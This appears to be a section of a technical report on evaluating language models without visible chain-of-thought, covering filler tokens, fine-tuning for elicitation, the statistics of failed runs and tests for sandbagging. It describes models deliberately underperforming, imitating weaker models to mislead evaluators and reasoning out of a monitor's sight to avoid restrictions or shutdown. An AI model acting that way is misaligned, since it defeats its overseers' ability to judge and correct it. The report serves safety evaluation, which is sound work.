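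The choice of filler also affects the score. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds, including animal names, digits of pi and rows of dots, and found that those that hurt Qwen3-235B most without worked examples were among the most helpful with ten examples. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped about ten points less than orderly ones on a question that combined a fact with a sum, and that very long filler stopped helping and eventually did harm. An evaluator therefore has to try several kinds and lengths, but each extra trial makes a high score by luck more likely. If a model's true score is 17 out of 100, chance alone will typically move a single run by nearly four tasks in either direction, so the best of 17 runs will probably overstate the model's ability. Choosing the filler on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another is safer.

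The filler's position also matters. Filler placed before the question gave little or no benefit in either group's experiments, which makes sense because the model can't work on the question while processing tokens that come before it.

### Does filler count as reasoning?

A test that rules out written reasoning can still allow 200 extra tokens of filler. The evaluator supplies the same filler for every question, so it can't contain an intermediate result that a reader could find. Whatever the model works out during those tokens stays in its internal state, which is the kind of ability the oversight question is about.

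Brauer and colleagues found that the models do compute at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 solved a chain of equations, they could read the value of a middle variable from its internal state at those positions in about 82% of the examples it got right. They then copied the internal state at those positions from one question into a run on another question with a different middle value. This changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, and in about 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the question the state was copied from.

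Filler can also help when the model can't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from using any earlier text, so nothing computed there could depend on the question. Without worked examples, filler still raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.7%, nearly the same gain as when those positions had access to the question. Some of the benefit must therefore have another source, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention. The source matters to anyone studying hidden reasoning, but less to an evaluator who wants the highest score the model can reach without visible reasoning.

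Filler that the model writes itself is more doubtful, because the model could vary the tokens from question to question and store information in them. It also brings back the selection effect. After seeing examples, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler correctly in 71% of attempts, and Brauer and colleagues calculated its improved accuracy from those attempts only. Evaluators can avoid both problems by supplying the filler themselves, at least where the company allows prefilling.

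### When a good score is suspect

Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic is the most striking result in the table, but also one of the least reliable. Anthropic does not allow prefilling for this model, so Baherwani and colleagues could only discard the outputs with visible working, which made up about 90% of the filler run. The abstract's figure for improvements, "up to 13 percentage points", does not cover this result.

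About 100 of the 1,000 problems were left, and Opus 4.6 solved more than 90% of them. Its score on all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 9%, if it would have failed every discarded problem, to about 99%, if it would have solved them all. The discarded problems were probably harder than average, but nobody knows by how much. The score without filler has a similar weakness, since its margin of error fits a sample of about 400 problems rather than 1,000. (The paper calls its margins 95% intervals, but they are the size of a single standard error.) The 30-point gain therefore comes from comparing scores on two different sets of problems, and an unknown part of it may be due to the difference between those sets. The seven-point gain on multiplication looks sounder because its margins fit the full 1,000.

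GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the nested arithmetic with no filler, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2%. This gap may not be entirely due to a better ability to solve the problems without visible reasoning. GPT-5.5 does not allow prefilling, and the researchers note that its results could be affected by selection effects. They do not report how often it wrote out its reasoning.

The margins of error fit a sample of roughly 900 problems or more, so the researchers probably didn't discard many of the model's outputs, and selection probably doesn't explain the score. The model may really be able to do this arithmetic at once, or it may have reasoned out of sight, because the researchers relied on a setting to disable its reasoning and note that they could not control how each provider ran its models. An outsider can't tell which. Until someone with access to the model checks every token it produced, the 99.8%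 is a poor basis for any claim about what GPT-5.5 can do without reasoning.

Qwen3.5-397B had the opposite problem. With ten worked examples, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its multiplication score by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while filler made of animal names, fruits or the words of the NATO alphabet lowered it to zero. The score fell because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long outputs, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. When the filler mixed Fibonacci numbers with animal names, a quarter of animal names was enough to make the model keep writing until the server timed out.

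An evaluator who tried only the animal names would have reported that the model couldn't do the task at all, when really its output format had broken down. The easiest way to guard against this mistake is to read a sample of the raw outputs, which evaluators should always do when a score is near zero. The way a provider runs a model can also change its score. Through an online service, the same Qwen model solved 99.3% of the same multiplication problems without filler, almost nine percentage points more than on the researchers' own machines. Evaluators therefore need to disclose their settings so that others can interpret the scores.

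### Training a model to answer at once

Prompts can only draw on what the model already does when someone asks in the right way. Fine-tuning goes further, and Schulz describes how to use it in a no-CoT test. The evaluator lets the model solve practice tasks with visible reasoning, keeps the questions and the final answers, and deletes the reasoning in between. A copy of the model then trains on these pairs, and the evaluator gives the copy a no-CoT run on tasks it has not seen. If the copy can't learn to do the tasks this way, that is some evidence that it needs the written steps. Schulz also suggests training a copy with filler where the reasoning would have been. In either case the training happens only for the evaluation, and the developer does not release the copy. (Fine-tuning can also help to reveal withheld effort, which a later section discusses.)

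The copy has to learn all at once to do without steps it used to rely on. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber instead started with examples that included the full working and gradually removed steps during training until only the question and answer remained. According to Baherwani and colleagues, models trained this way solved more than half of the GSM8K school maths problems with no visible reasoning. That result is old by the standards of the field, but it shows that training can reduce a model's need for written steps. A developer who wanted cheaper, shorter answers could reduce that need without meaning to weaken a monitor.

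Baherwani and colleagues tried two other forms of training on Qwen3-235B. In one, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct products of four-digit numbers and let the model write only filler before its answer. Its score without filler or worked examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on filler sequences and answers from Opus 4.5, and its ordinary no-CoT score also rose. Filler gave the trained model no additional benefit in either case. After the reinforcement learning, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, on 10,000 problems.

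They had hoped to strengthen the effect of filler, so this was largely a negative result for them. It is more encouraging for an evaluator, because training raised the score even though the filler didn't matter. This is only one model, and others may respond differently, so it makes sense to test the trained copy both with and without filler and use the higher score.

### When training starts to teach

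An evaluator who trains the copy with too many practice tasks and too much computing power might give it an ability that the original never had. The score would then be for a model that nobody plans to release.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls training elicitation if it only makes behaviour the model could already reach more reliable, and creation if it extends what the model can reach. By this standard, if the untrained model multiplies two particular numbers correctly once in 50 attempts and the trained copy does so every time, the training has elicited the ability. A higher score after training doesn't show which of the two has happened. The type of training doesn't either, so we can't assume that fine-tuning on examples brings out old abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones.

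A simple check is to let the untrained model attempt each task many times. If it never succeeds, it is more likely that training taught it the task. The check works for an eight-digit product, which nobody gets right by guessing. It fails on multiple-choice questions, where any model will eventually guess the correct letter.

A different approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the observation that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce exactly the same score before training. They expect the two to differ in how much information the model has to take from the training data before it improves. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), adds up how much worse the model did during training than it does at the end:

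EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training answer just before training on it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second, and so on for all *n* examples. *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Loss is measured in bits and is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. A probability of 1 in 16 gives a loss of 4 bits, and 1 in 2 gives a loss of 1 bit.

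Suppose two models both start at 4 bits and end at 1 bit after training on 1,000 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after one example. Its EDL is 3 bits, since only the first term is above zero. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so it averages 1.5 bits worse than its final level, and its EDL is about 1,500 bits. An evaluator who looked only at scores before and after training could not tell these models apart. But the first seems to have needed only a hint about what the evaluator wanted, while the second had to learn the task.

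A single example can have such a large effect because it can rule out many possibilities. In Donoway and colleagues' illustration, the correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. A model that can produce all three needs only one example to find out which is wanted. Teaching tends to take more examples, since a task may have many separate parts and the model has to encounter each of them. If there are 50 parts and each training example covers one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

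*Bits That Count* applied EDL to several families of models and to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly contain a new skill, which means much of what fine-tuning achieves must be elicitation.

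There is still no sharp boundary. EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so two evaluators could get different values for the same model. A fast early improvement may also come from learning the answer format. To separate this from the ability itself, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The distinction matters less in a no-CoT test, because a model whose only problem is that it isn't used to answering in one word has the ability the evaluator is looking for.

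Qwen3-235B's multiplication scores, for example, suggest that most of its improvement from reinforcement learning was elicitation of ability it already had. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 42.0% to 66.5%, but ten worked examples alone had brought the model to about 70% before that training. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran these tests separately and their scores without examples varied a good deal.

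### The invented example again

In the invented example, the model solved 62 of 100 tasks with visible reasoning and 9 in a no-CoT run. Suppose the developer adds ten worked examples to the no-CoT prompt and tries several kinds of filler, using a separate set of tasks to choose the best one. If the model then solves 17 of the 100 tasks, the first no-CoT run missed at least eight tasks that the model could solve without visible reasoning, nearly as many as the nine it counted.

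The developer then fine-tunes a copy on the answers to 2,000 practice tasks, with the reasoning removed, and the copy solves 24. The gap between the best no-CoT score and the score with visible reasoning has shrunk from 53 tasks to 38, and nothing about the released model has changed. (Strictly, the developer should also give the model worked examples and training in the run with visible reasoning. Otherwise part of any change in the gap reflects unequal preparation.)

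The copy's progress during training helps show whether the released model could already do the last seven tasks. If the copy reached 23 after the first 20 practice tasks and hardly improved after that, the model could almost certainly do these tasks already, and 24 is the fairer estimate of what it can do without writing. If the copy stayed at 17 for the first thousand practice tasks and then began to climb, it probably learned something new from the training, and 17 is the closer estimate for the released model. The 24 would still matter if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, because anyone with 2,000 practice tasks could then do the same training.

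## What a failed run without reasoning proves

A model may still fail most tasks in a no-CoT run even after an evaluator has tried worked examples, filler and fine-tuning. A success shows that the model could do the task under the conditions of that run, but a failure is evidence against the ability only to the extent that the test would have revealed it. A failure is therefore weak evidence when a brief test could easily have missed the ability, and good evidence when the evaluator has searched thoroughly with methods likely to reveal it.

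*No-CoT ability* is the ability to do a task without writing any reasoning. A model can lack it and still be dangerous when allowed to write out its reasoning.

### The four outcomes

In the invented example, the model solved 62 of 100 tasks with visible reasoning and 9 in the developer's first no-CoT run. Suppose the two sets of successes overlap like this:

| With visible reasoning | Without it | Tasks | What the pair of results supports |
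|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 8 | The model can probably do the task without writing |
| Pass | Fail | 54 | The model can do the task and may need written steps |
| Fail | Pass | 1 | The model can probably do the task, and the run with visible reasoning missed it |
| Fail | Fail | 37 | Very little, because the task or the grading may be at fault |

The eight double passes should worry a developer who relies on a monitor, but they may exaggerate how well the model reasons silently. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year first, or it could answer "United States" because it has often seen that name near hers. Memorised answers can also make silent reasoning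 look better than it is. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known maths sets without visible reasoning and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, which suggests that it had seen the answers. A memorised answer to a dangerous question can still do harm, so the pass counts for that question, but it is weak evidence that the model could answer new ones.

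The single task that the model solved only without visible reasoning could easily be luck, since the software draws tokens at random. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Some of the 54 results in the second row may also be due to chance, and several attempts per task in each condition would show how many.

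A no-CoT score that is higher over a whole set of tasks needs another explanation. The reasoning may lead the model astray, or it may reach the token limit before the model answers. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), for example, capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens and included the cases that hit the cap in its results. Under such a cap, a model that could have answered at once may fail because it runs out of tokens while still reasoning. The evaluator should raise the cap and repeat the run. Until then, the higher score is the better evidence of ability, as it was for Qwen-7B on programming.

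### The run with visible reasoning as a control

A laboratory that tests water for bacteria also tests a *positive control*, a sample to which it has added the bacteria. If the control comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and a negative result for the real water is not evidence that the water is clean.

For the 54 tasks in the second row, the run with visible reasoning rules out some other explanations for the no-CoT failure. It shows that each task has a solution, that the model understood it and was willing to answer, and that the grading software accepts a correct answer.

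*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports results for Opus 4.5 on 907 competition maths problems. The author used the same model to extract the problems from PDF files, with no serious checks, and suspected that at least 2% had faulty answers. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without visible reasoning. With up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the whole set and 97.6% of the easier problems. Faulty problems can therefore explain only a small part of the 55% it failed without reasoning.

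A run with visible reasoning is a weaker control than a laboratory's, because a laboratory runs both samples through the same procedure. A model's success with two pages of working doesn't show that the no-CoT prompt would have brought out an ability to solve the task without them. To check whether the no-CoT format works, the evaluator can use it, with the same grading software, on tasks that the model can certainly do without written reasoning. If the model fails those too, the format is at fault.

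When the model fails both with and without reasoning, the evaluator has no successful run to use as a control. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a diagnosis, since the wording may be ambiguous, the software may have misread the answer, or the model may have produced a bad output by accident. The 37 tasks in the last row could be broken, or too hard for the model under any conditions. If a human expert or another model solved some of them, that would show that those tasks and their grading work, but not that this model had understood the question.

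Tasks that the model can't do even with visible reasoning also distort the headline number. If the developer added 100 impossible tasks to the set, the no-CoT score would fall from 9% to 4.5% without any change in the model. A better figure for the oversight question leaves out all such tasks. Of the 62 tasks that the model can do with visible reasoning, it solved eight without it, or 13%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 23%.

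### How much one failure should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the quality of the test matters. If 100 of 200 models can do a certain task without writing out their reasoning and 100 can't, an evaluator who draws one at random and knows nothing else about it should start with a 50% probability that it can.

Suppose the evaluator's test is weak and misses the ability 40% of the time, perhaps because the prompt is clumsy. An incapable model fails 98% of the time and passes the other 2% by luck. So 40 of the capable models fail, along with 98 of the incapable ones. Of the 138 failures, 40 come from models that have the ability:

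40 / (40 + 98) ≈ 29%

A single failure has lowered the probability from 50% to 29%. With a better test, which misses the ability only 10% of the time, the calculation becomes

10 / (10 + 98) ≈ 9%

A failure on the better test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than a failure on the weak test. The miss rate hardly affects the strength of evidence from a success. On the weak test, 60 capable models and two incapable ones pass, so a model that passes has a 97% probability of having the ability. On the better test, the probability is 98%. A success is weaker evidence when incapable models can pass the test, as with a four-option multiple-choice question. If a quarter of them guess correctly on the weak test, the probability that a model that passes has the ability falls to about 71%.

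How much a failure proves also depends on how confident the evaluator was before the test. If the evaluator was 90% confident that the model had the ability, perhaps because similar models do, a failure on the weak test lowers that confidence to 79%, and a failure on the better test lowers it to 48%.

Repeating a weak test may add little evidence, because a prompt that misled a model once can mislead it again. Two failures would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 14% if the misses were independent, but the second failure adds nothing if the prompt always misleads the same models. Trying a different method is more informative. On a set of arithmetic problems, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% without help. Filler lowered the score to 31.8%, while stating the problem ten times instead of once raised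 it to 68.3%, an improvement that more runs with the same filler would not have revealed.

The 40% and 10% figures are invented, and evaluators rarely know the real miss rate. To measure it, they would need models they know have the ability but don't show it.

### What the 100 tasks can show

Because the developer gave the model the same 100 tasks in both runs, it can compare the results task by task. The 8 double passes and 37 double failures cancel out, so the gap depends only on the tasks with different results, 54 − 1 = 53. For a paired gap like this, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* gives the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample of tasks to another:

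SE = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(55 − 28.09) / 100 ≈ 0.052

Here *b* is 54, *c* is 1 and *n* is 100. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about ten points, on each side of the gap, so it runs from about 43 to 63 points.

*McNemar's test* asks how surprising the split of 54 to 1 would be if visible reasoning made no difference. Each of the 55 tasks would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, with a small correction for the fact that tasks come in whole numbers:

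χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 52² / 55 ≈ 49.2

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. An exact calculation puts the chance of a split at least this uneven at about 3 in 10¹⁵. (*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 tasks have different results.)

Such a small probability can make the result look more conclusive than it is. It rules out the idea that visible reasoning made no difference in these two runs, which hardly anyone would have believed. A poorly written no-CoT prompt or a model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same statistic.

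For the 9 successes without CoT, the Wilson method, which stays accurate on small samples, gives an interval of about 5% to 16%. The simpler method based on the bell curve gives about 3% to 15%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that bell-curve intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, including in paired comparisons. The choice of method matters more for scores near zero than for the gap, whose interval changes little. Newcombe's method, which also suits small samples, gives 42 to 62 points for the gap.

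None of these intervals accounts for a bad test. In the previous section, the same model solved 17 tasks after the developer improved the prompt, and a fine-tuned copy solved 24. Both results are above the interval of 5% to 16%. The interval fairly estimated how the model would do on more tasks of the same kind with the same prompt, but it underestimated what the model could do.

### Why zero successes is not a zero rate

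Suppose the model fails a task in all 60 of 60 independent attempts. The bell-curve method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to find the highest success rate, *p*, that would still produce 60 failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

A true rate near 5% is therefore still compatible with the result. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

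1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ ≈ 39%

To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failures without a success, and to reach 0.1% about 3,000.

How much those ten tries matter depends on the kind of danger. Someone attacking a website can often see at once whether an attempt worked and easily make another, but a wrong step in growing a virus may set the work back by weeks. The calculation also assumes 60 attempts at one task. If the model instead failed 60 different tasks once each, a 5% success rate could mean that it can reliably do one task in 20 and never does the others. In that case, more tries at a task it can't do won't help.

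### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A *floor effect* occurs when a model scores so close to zero that the test can't show whether it has improved or how close it came to a correct answer. Baherwani and colleagues say filler didn't help Qwen3-235B on nested arithmetic because the model's starting score was very low. If filler had doubled the model's chance of solving the hardest problems from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, a test of 1,000 problems would have missed it.

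A *ceiling effect* hides differences at the high end of the scale, as on the story questions, nearly all of which Qwen3-32B could answer without reasoning. Floors and ceilings also hide a need for visible reasoning, because the gap between the runs with and without it is zero when every task is so easy that the model passes both runs or so hard that it fails both.

The remedy is to test the model on tasks that range from trivial to very hard. When each problem was stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the competition problems that it had estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes. Its success rate fell fairly smoothly as the problems got harder. A failure on a much harder problem fits this trend, so it is more believable than a failure with no easier problems to compare it to.

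An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers can use them to tell a near miss from a complete failure, as Balesni and colleagues did in the two-hop experiments.

### How far the failure counts against the ability

A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability whenever a model with that ability would have been less likely to fail. This evidence can become strong, though no number of failures proves the ability absent. Many researchers go further and hold that tests can only set a lower bound on what a model can do, a view that Mahran (2026) calls a commonplace of AI evaluation in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

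Suppose the developer in the example has run both kinds of control, tried several prompts and fine-tuned a copy, and the model still solves few tasks without writing out its reasoning. If the tasks need many steps in sequence, theory gives an independent reason to expect failure. Fine-tuning also rules out many accidental causes of failure, and perhaps some deliberate ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose, and found that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in all of them. They caution that fine-tuning may restore performance more easily in these artificially trained models than in a model that hides an ability for reasons of its own.

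The 62 tasks solved with visible reasoning also support this case. A model that wanted to seem harmless would normally do badly in both runs, because the higher score could bring restrictions. To deliberately score 62 with visible reasoning and 9 without it, the model would have to hide only its no-CoT ability, which makes sense only if it knows that someone will draw conclusions from the difference.

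Even careful researchers can conclude too much from a failure. Balesni, Korbak and Evans published the first version of the two-hop experiments in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024). They used good controls, checked for near misses and tried to fix the failure. They also tested nine leading models on real facts, and reported that models failed completely without visible reasoning in more than half of the question categories. They concluded that language models seem to lack a general ability to combine facts without visible reasoning. They withdrew this conclusion in the revised version, after Llama 3 8B combined invented facts with real ones. The models did fail in the original experiment, but that result held only under the experiment's conditions.

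Mahran objects more generally that an evaluator can grade only the differences it can perceive. A model that perceives at least as many differences can work out how a weaker model would answer and answer the same way, and no test of behaviour can distinguish an exact imitation from a weaker model. More elicitation doesn't help if the model keeps up the imitation. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

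This result shows what is possible in principle but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Mahran's proof also assumes that the model can compute the imitation, which in a no-CoT run it would have to do without writing out any steps. That requirement offers limited reassurance, because producing a wrong answer takes little computation.

The earlier figures show how much the possibility matters. Of the 100 capable models, suppose 20 fail on purpose, and the better test misses 10% of the other 80. Then 28 capable models fail along with the 98 incapable ones, and the probability that a failing model has the ability is 22% instead of 9%. Even a test that never missed a cooperative model would leave 17%. Past a certain point, the developer gains more from evidence that the model is trying than from a better prompt. (The next section covers the signs of holding back.)

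A failed run without reasoning seems to support more than a lower bound on capability, as long as the claim is narrow. The developer can say that this version of the model, with these prompts and this training, probably solves between 5% and 16% of tasks like these without writing out its reasoning, assuming it was trying. Evaluators often leave such conditions out, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without them is really a claim about a testing configuration.

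Judging when the developer has tried enough is harder. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for about as much elicitation as a motivated attacker would do, but says that some further improvement will always be possible and that the right amount is an open question.

Even a well-supported success rate of 9% would not show that the model is incapable. The first part of Schulz's safety argument requires that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, but the model did nine of the proxy tasks without one. The developer would have to show that these nine are harmless on their own, or find another safety argument that covers them.

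### Why the result says little about a later model

Even when a failure supports a claim about one model, it may be no evidence about its successor. On the arithmetic problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, GPT-4 scored 10.5% without visible reasoning or other help, GPT-4o 15.0% and GPT-5.1 15.7%. Later scores rose faster than that trend would predict. GPT-5.2 scored 25.0%, and Baherwani and colleagues recorded 99.8% for GPT-5.5 on problems built in the same way, though part of that jump may come from reasoning they couldn't see.

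Findings about test methods also go out of date. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, so an evaluator could reasonably have left filler out of later no-CoT tests. But filler had a measurable effect from Claude 3 Opus onwards, and this was discovered only several model generations later. A test that was thorough for one model can therefore have a high miss rate for the next.

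Changes in design could make an older model's failures without reasoning a poor guide to what a new model can do. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how far their designs allow models to reason without writing. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to measure this, based on the longest chain of calculation a model can complete without passing through something readable, such as a written token. If a new model feeds its internal state back into itself, that chain may be far longer than its predecessor's, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the new model from the older one's failures.

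METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, limited its risk judgment on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the next six months. It concluded that further development over that period would pose low risk for the threats it studied if trends held, even on an aggressive extrapolation, but it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend. Besides test scores, it used the model's reasoning traces and what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. A developer with only a failed no-CoT run has less evidence and should repeat the test on each new model, including fine-tuned versions of the old one.

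## Telling a need for reasoning from withheld effort

In the invented example, the no-CoT score rose from 9 tasks to 17 with better prompts and to 24 with fine-tuning, compared with 62 with visible reasoning. These scores don't show whether the model was trying. If it needs written reasoning for the remaining tasks, a monitor can check that reasoning. If it is holding back, it can do some of those tasks without written reasoning, which leaves the monitor nothing to check, and the developer also has a model that misleads its evaluators.

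### Refusal, trained underperformance and sandbagging

When a model openly refuses a task, an evaluator can normally see this in the reply. A no-CoT run can hide the refusal. If the format allows only a single letter, a model that would otherwise refuse has to give some letter, and the evaluator records a wrong answer. Using a helpful-only version of the model removes most of this problem.

*Trained underperformance* occurs when training leaves a model with an ability that it doesn't show under certain conditions. This can happen by accident. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a developer may try to remove a dangerous ability with a method that only suppresses it, or may train away explicit refusals and end up with a model that quietly gives poor answers instead. A malicious developer could also do it on purpose, to get a model through its safety tests.

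A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms because it expects a high score to lead to consequences such as retraining or restrictions. This is the hardest case to study, since researchers would have to find such a model and know what it could really do. Instead, they mostly study models they have prompted or trained to underperform. Nearly all the evidence below comes from these stand-ins, and a model that underperforms for its own reasons might behave differently.

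### What each explanation predicts

A model that needs reasoning to do a task should, in principle, leave different evidence from one that is withholding effort. Researchers have tested some of the predicted differences, but others are only plausible.

| Prediction | Would point to | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall steadily as tasks need more dependent steps | Need for reasoning | Seen in ordinary models, but imitation of a weaker model would look the same |
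| Wrong answers are near misses | Need for reasoning | Plausible only |
| Filler brings gradual gains | Need for reasoning | Some ordinary models gain and others don't |
| Comparable models show similar falls | Need for reasoning | Plausible only |
| Failures have no relation to difficulty | Withheld effort | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Multiple-choice scores fall below chance | Withheld effort | Tested, and the result depends on the instruction |
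| One demonstration brings sudden recovery | Withheld effort | Tested, and common in models trained to underperform, but honest models sometimes improve too |

The steady fall in accuracy as problems get longer has the best support. He and colleagues trained small networks and found that those with more layers could follow more rotations, though each had a limit. A model that ran out of steps in this way should do well on short problems and badly on long ones. But a model that copied a smaller model's answers would show the same pattern, because the smaller model also does worse on long problems.

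A lack of near misses does not prove that a model is holding back. Near misses seem reasonable to expect from a model that completes six steps of a seven-step calculation, but they don't always appear. In the two-hop experiments of Balesni and colleagues, models that could answer when they reasoned in writing showed no sign of having come close when they had to answer immediately.

Evaluators also need to take care when choosing which models to compare, because two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of practice at answering immediately. If one does unusually badly, that is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't evidence that the model deliberately withheld effort.

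Failures unrelated to difficulty would be more suspicious. For example, a model might multiply four-digit numbers correctly but fail with three-digit ones. Even this can have an innocent cause, such as a prompt that breaks the answer format on one set of tasks.

### Scores below chance

Clinicians face a similar problem when a patient may be exaggerating memory loss. In a *symptom validity test*, the patient has to choose between fixed options. For instance, a clinician might show a series of pictures, then later show pairs of pictures and ask which one in each pair was in the series. A patient who remembers nothing will be right about half the time. One who is right far less often must be recognising many of the correct pictures and choosing the others.

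The same logic works with four options. Suppose the developer turns its 100 tasks into four-choice questions, and the model gets 12 right in a no-CoT run. Pure guessing would give 25 on average, and the chance of 12 or fewer correct guesses is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 12 and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 100. A score this low would come up about once in a thousand tests of a model that guessed. It would be unsurprising for a model that recognised 52 of the correct answers, avoided them all and guessed on the other 48, since that model would average exactly 12.

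A score of 17 or fewer has a probability of 3.8%, so it would be significant at the conventional 5% level. An evaluator who used 17 as the cutoff for each of 12 subjects would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so the cutoff has to be stricter when there are many comparisons. Questions with tempting wrong options can also push a model below chance when it isn't withholding effort, because it may have learned a common misconception.

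A model can easily avoid detection, however. A model that can do only 9 of the tasks and guesses on the rest should score about 32. A model that can do all of them could aim for the same score, and its total would look normal. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking. The test therefore seldom detects withheld effort, but a clear positive result is strong evidence of it.

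Cacioli looked for below-chance scores in three small models, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and to answer with a single letter and no explanation. All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answers as before. Llama 3 8B shifted towards particular options instead of avoiding correct answers. It chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its score by almost 33 points.

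When Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's scores fell to between 2.4% and 12.0%, and Phi's to between 3.0% and 8.4%. Both models could evidently avoid correct answers, even though they did not do so when told to underperform.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested whether the preference for E and F came from the original order of the options by rotating them so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With the rotated options, it scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If most of the correct answers had been at A, Llama would have scored below chance and looked as if it were avoiding answers it knew. An evaluator should therefore spread the correct answers evenly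 over the positions.

The evidence for a fixed preference is weaker for individual questions. Cacioli decided in advance to call the pattern confirmed only if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation. It did so on 37.3%, which left the result ambiguous. Only one model showed the pattern, and Cacioli does not know how often honest models would show it under other unusual prompts. An uneven spread of letters is a warning sign that is easy to check for, but a more capable model might not use such a crude method.

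Larger models can score below chance when the prompt pushes them towards wrong answers. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models an incentive to answer incorrectly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% on MMLU and 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Guessing would give about 25% on both. Unless many replies were unusable, the model must have recognised some correct answers and avoided them.

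Together, these results suggest that a model scoring below chance is deliberately giving wrong answers, since it would not need to score that low just to appear weak.

### A test for hiding near a limit

The order of a model's successes might also reveal that it is withholding effort. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. The simulated agent takes 50 safety tests and earns a higher score for a more dangerous response. If its running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise, they release it, and it can then act freely.

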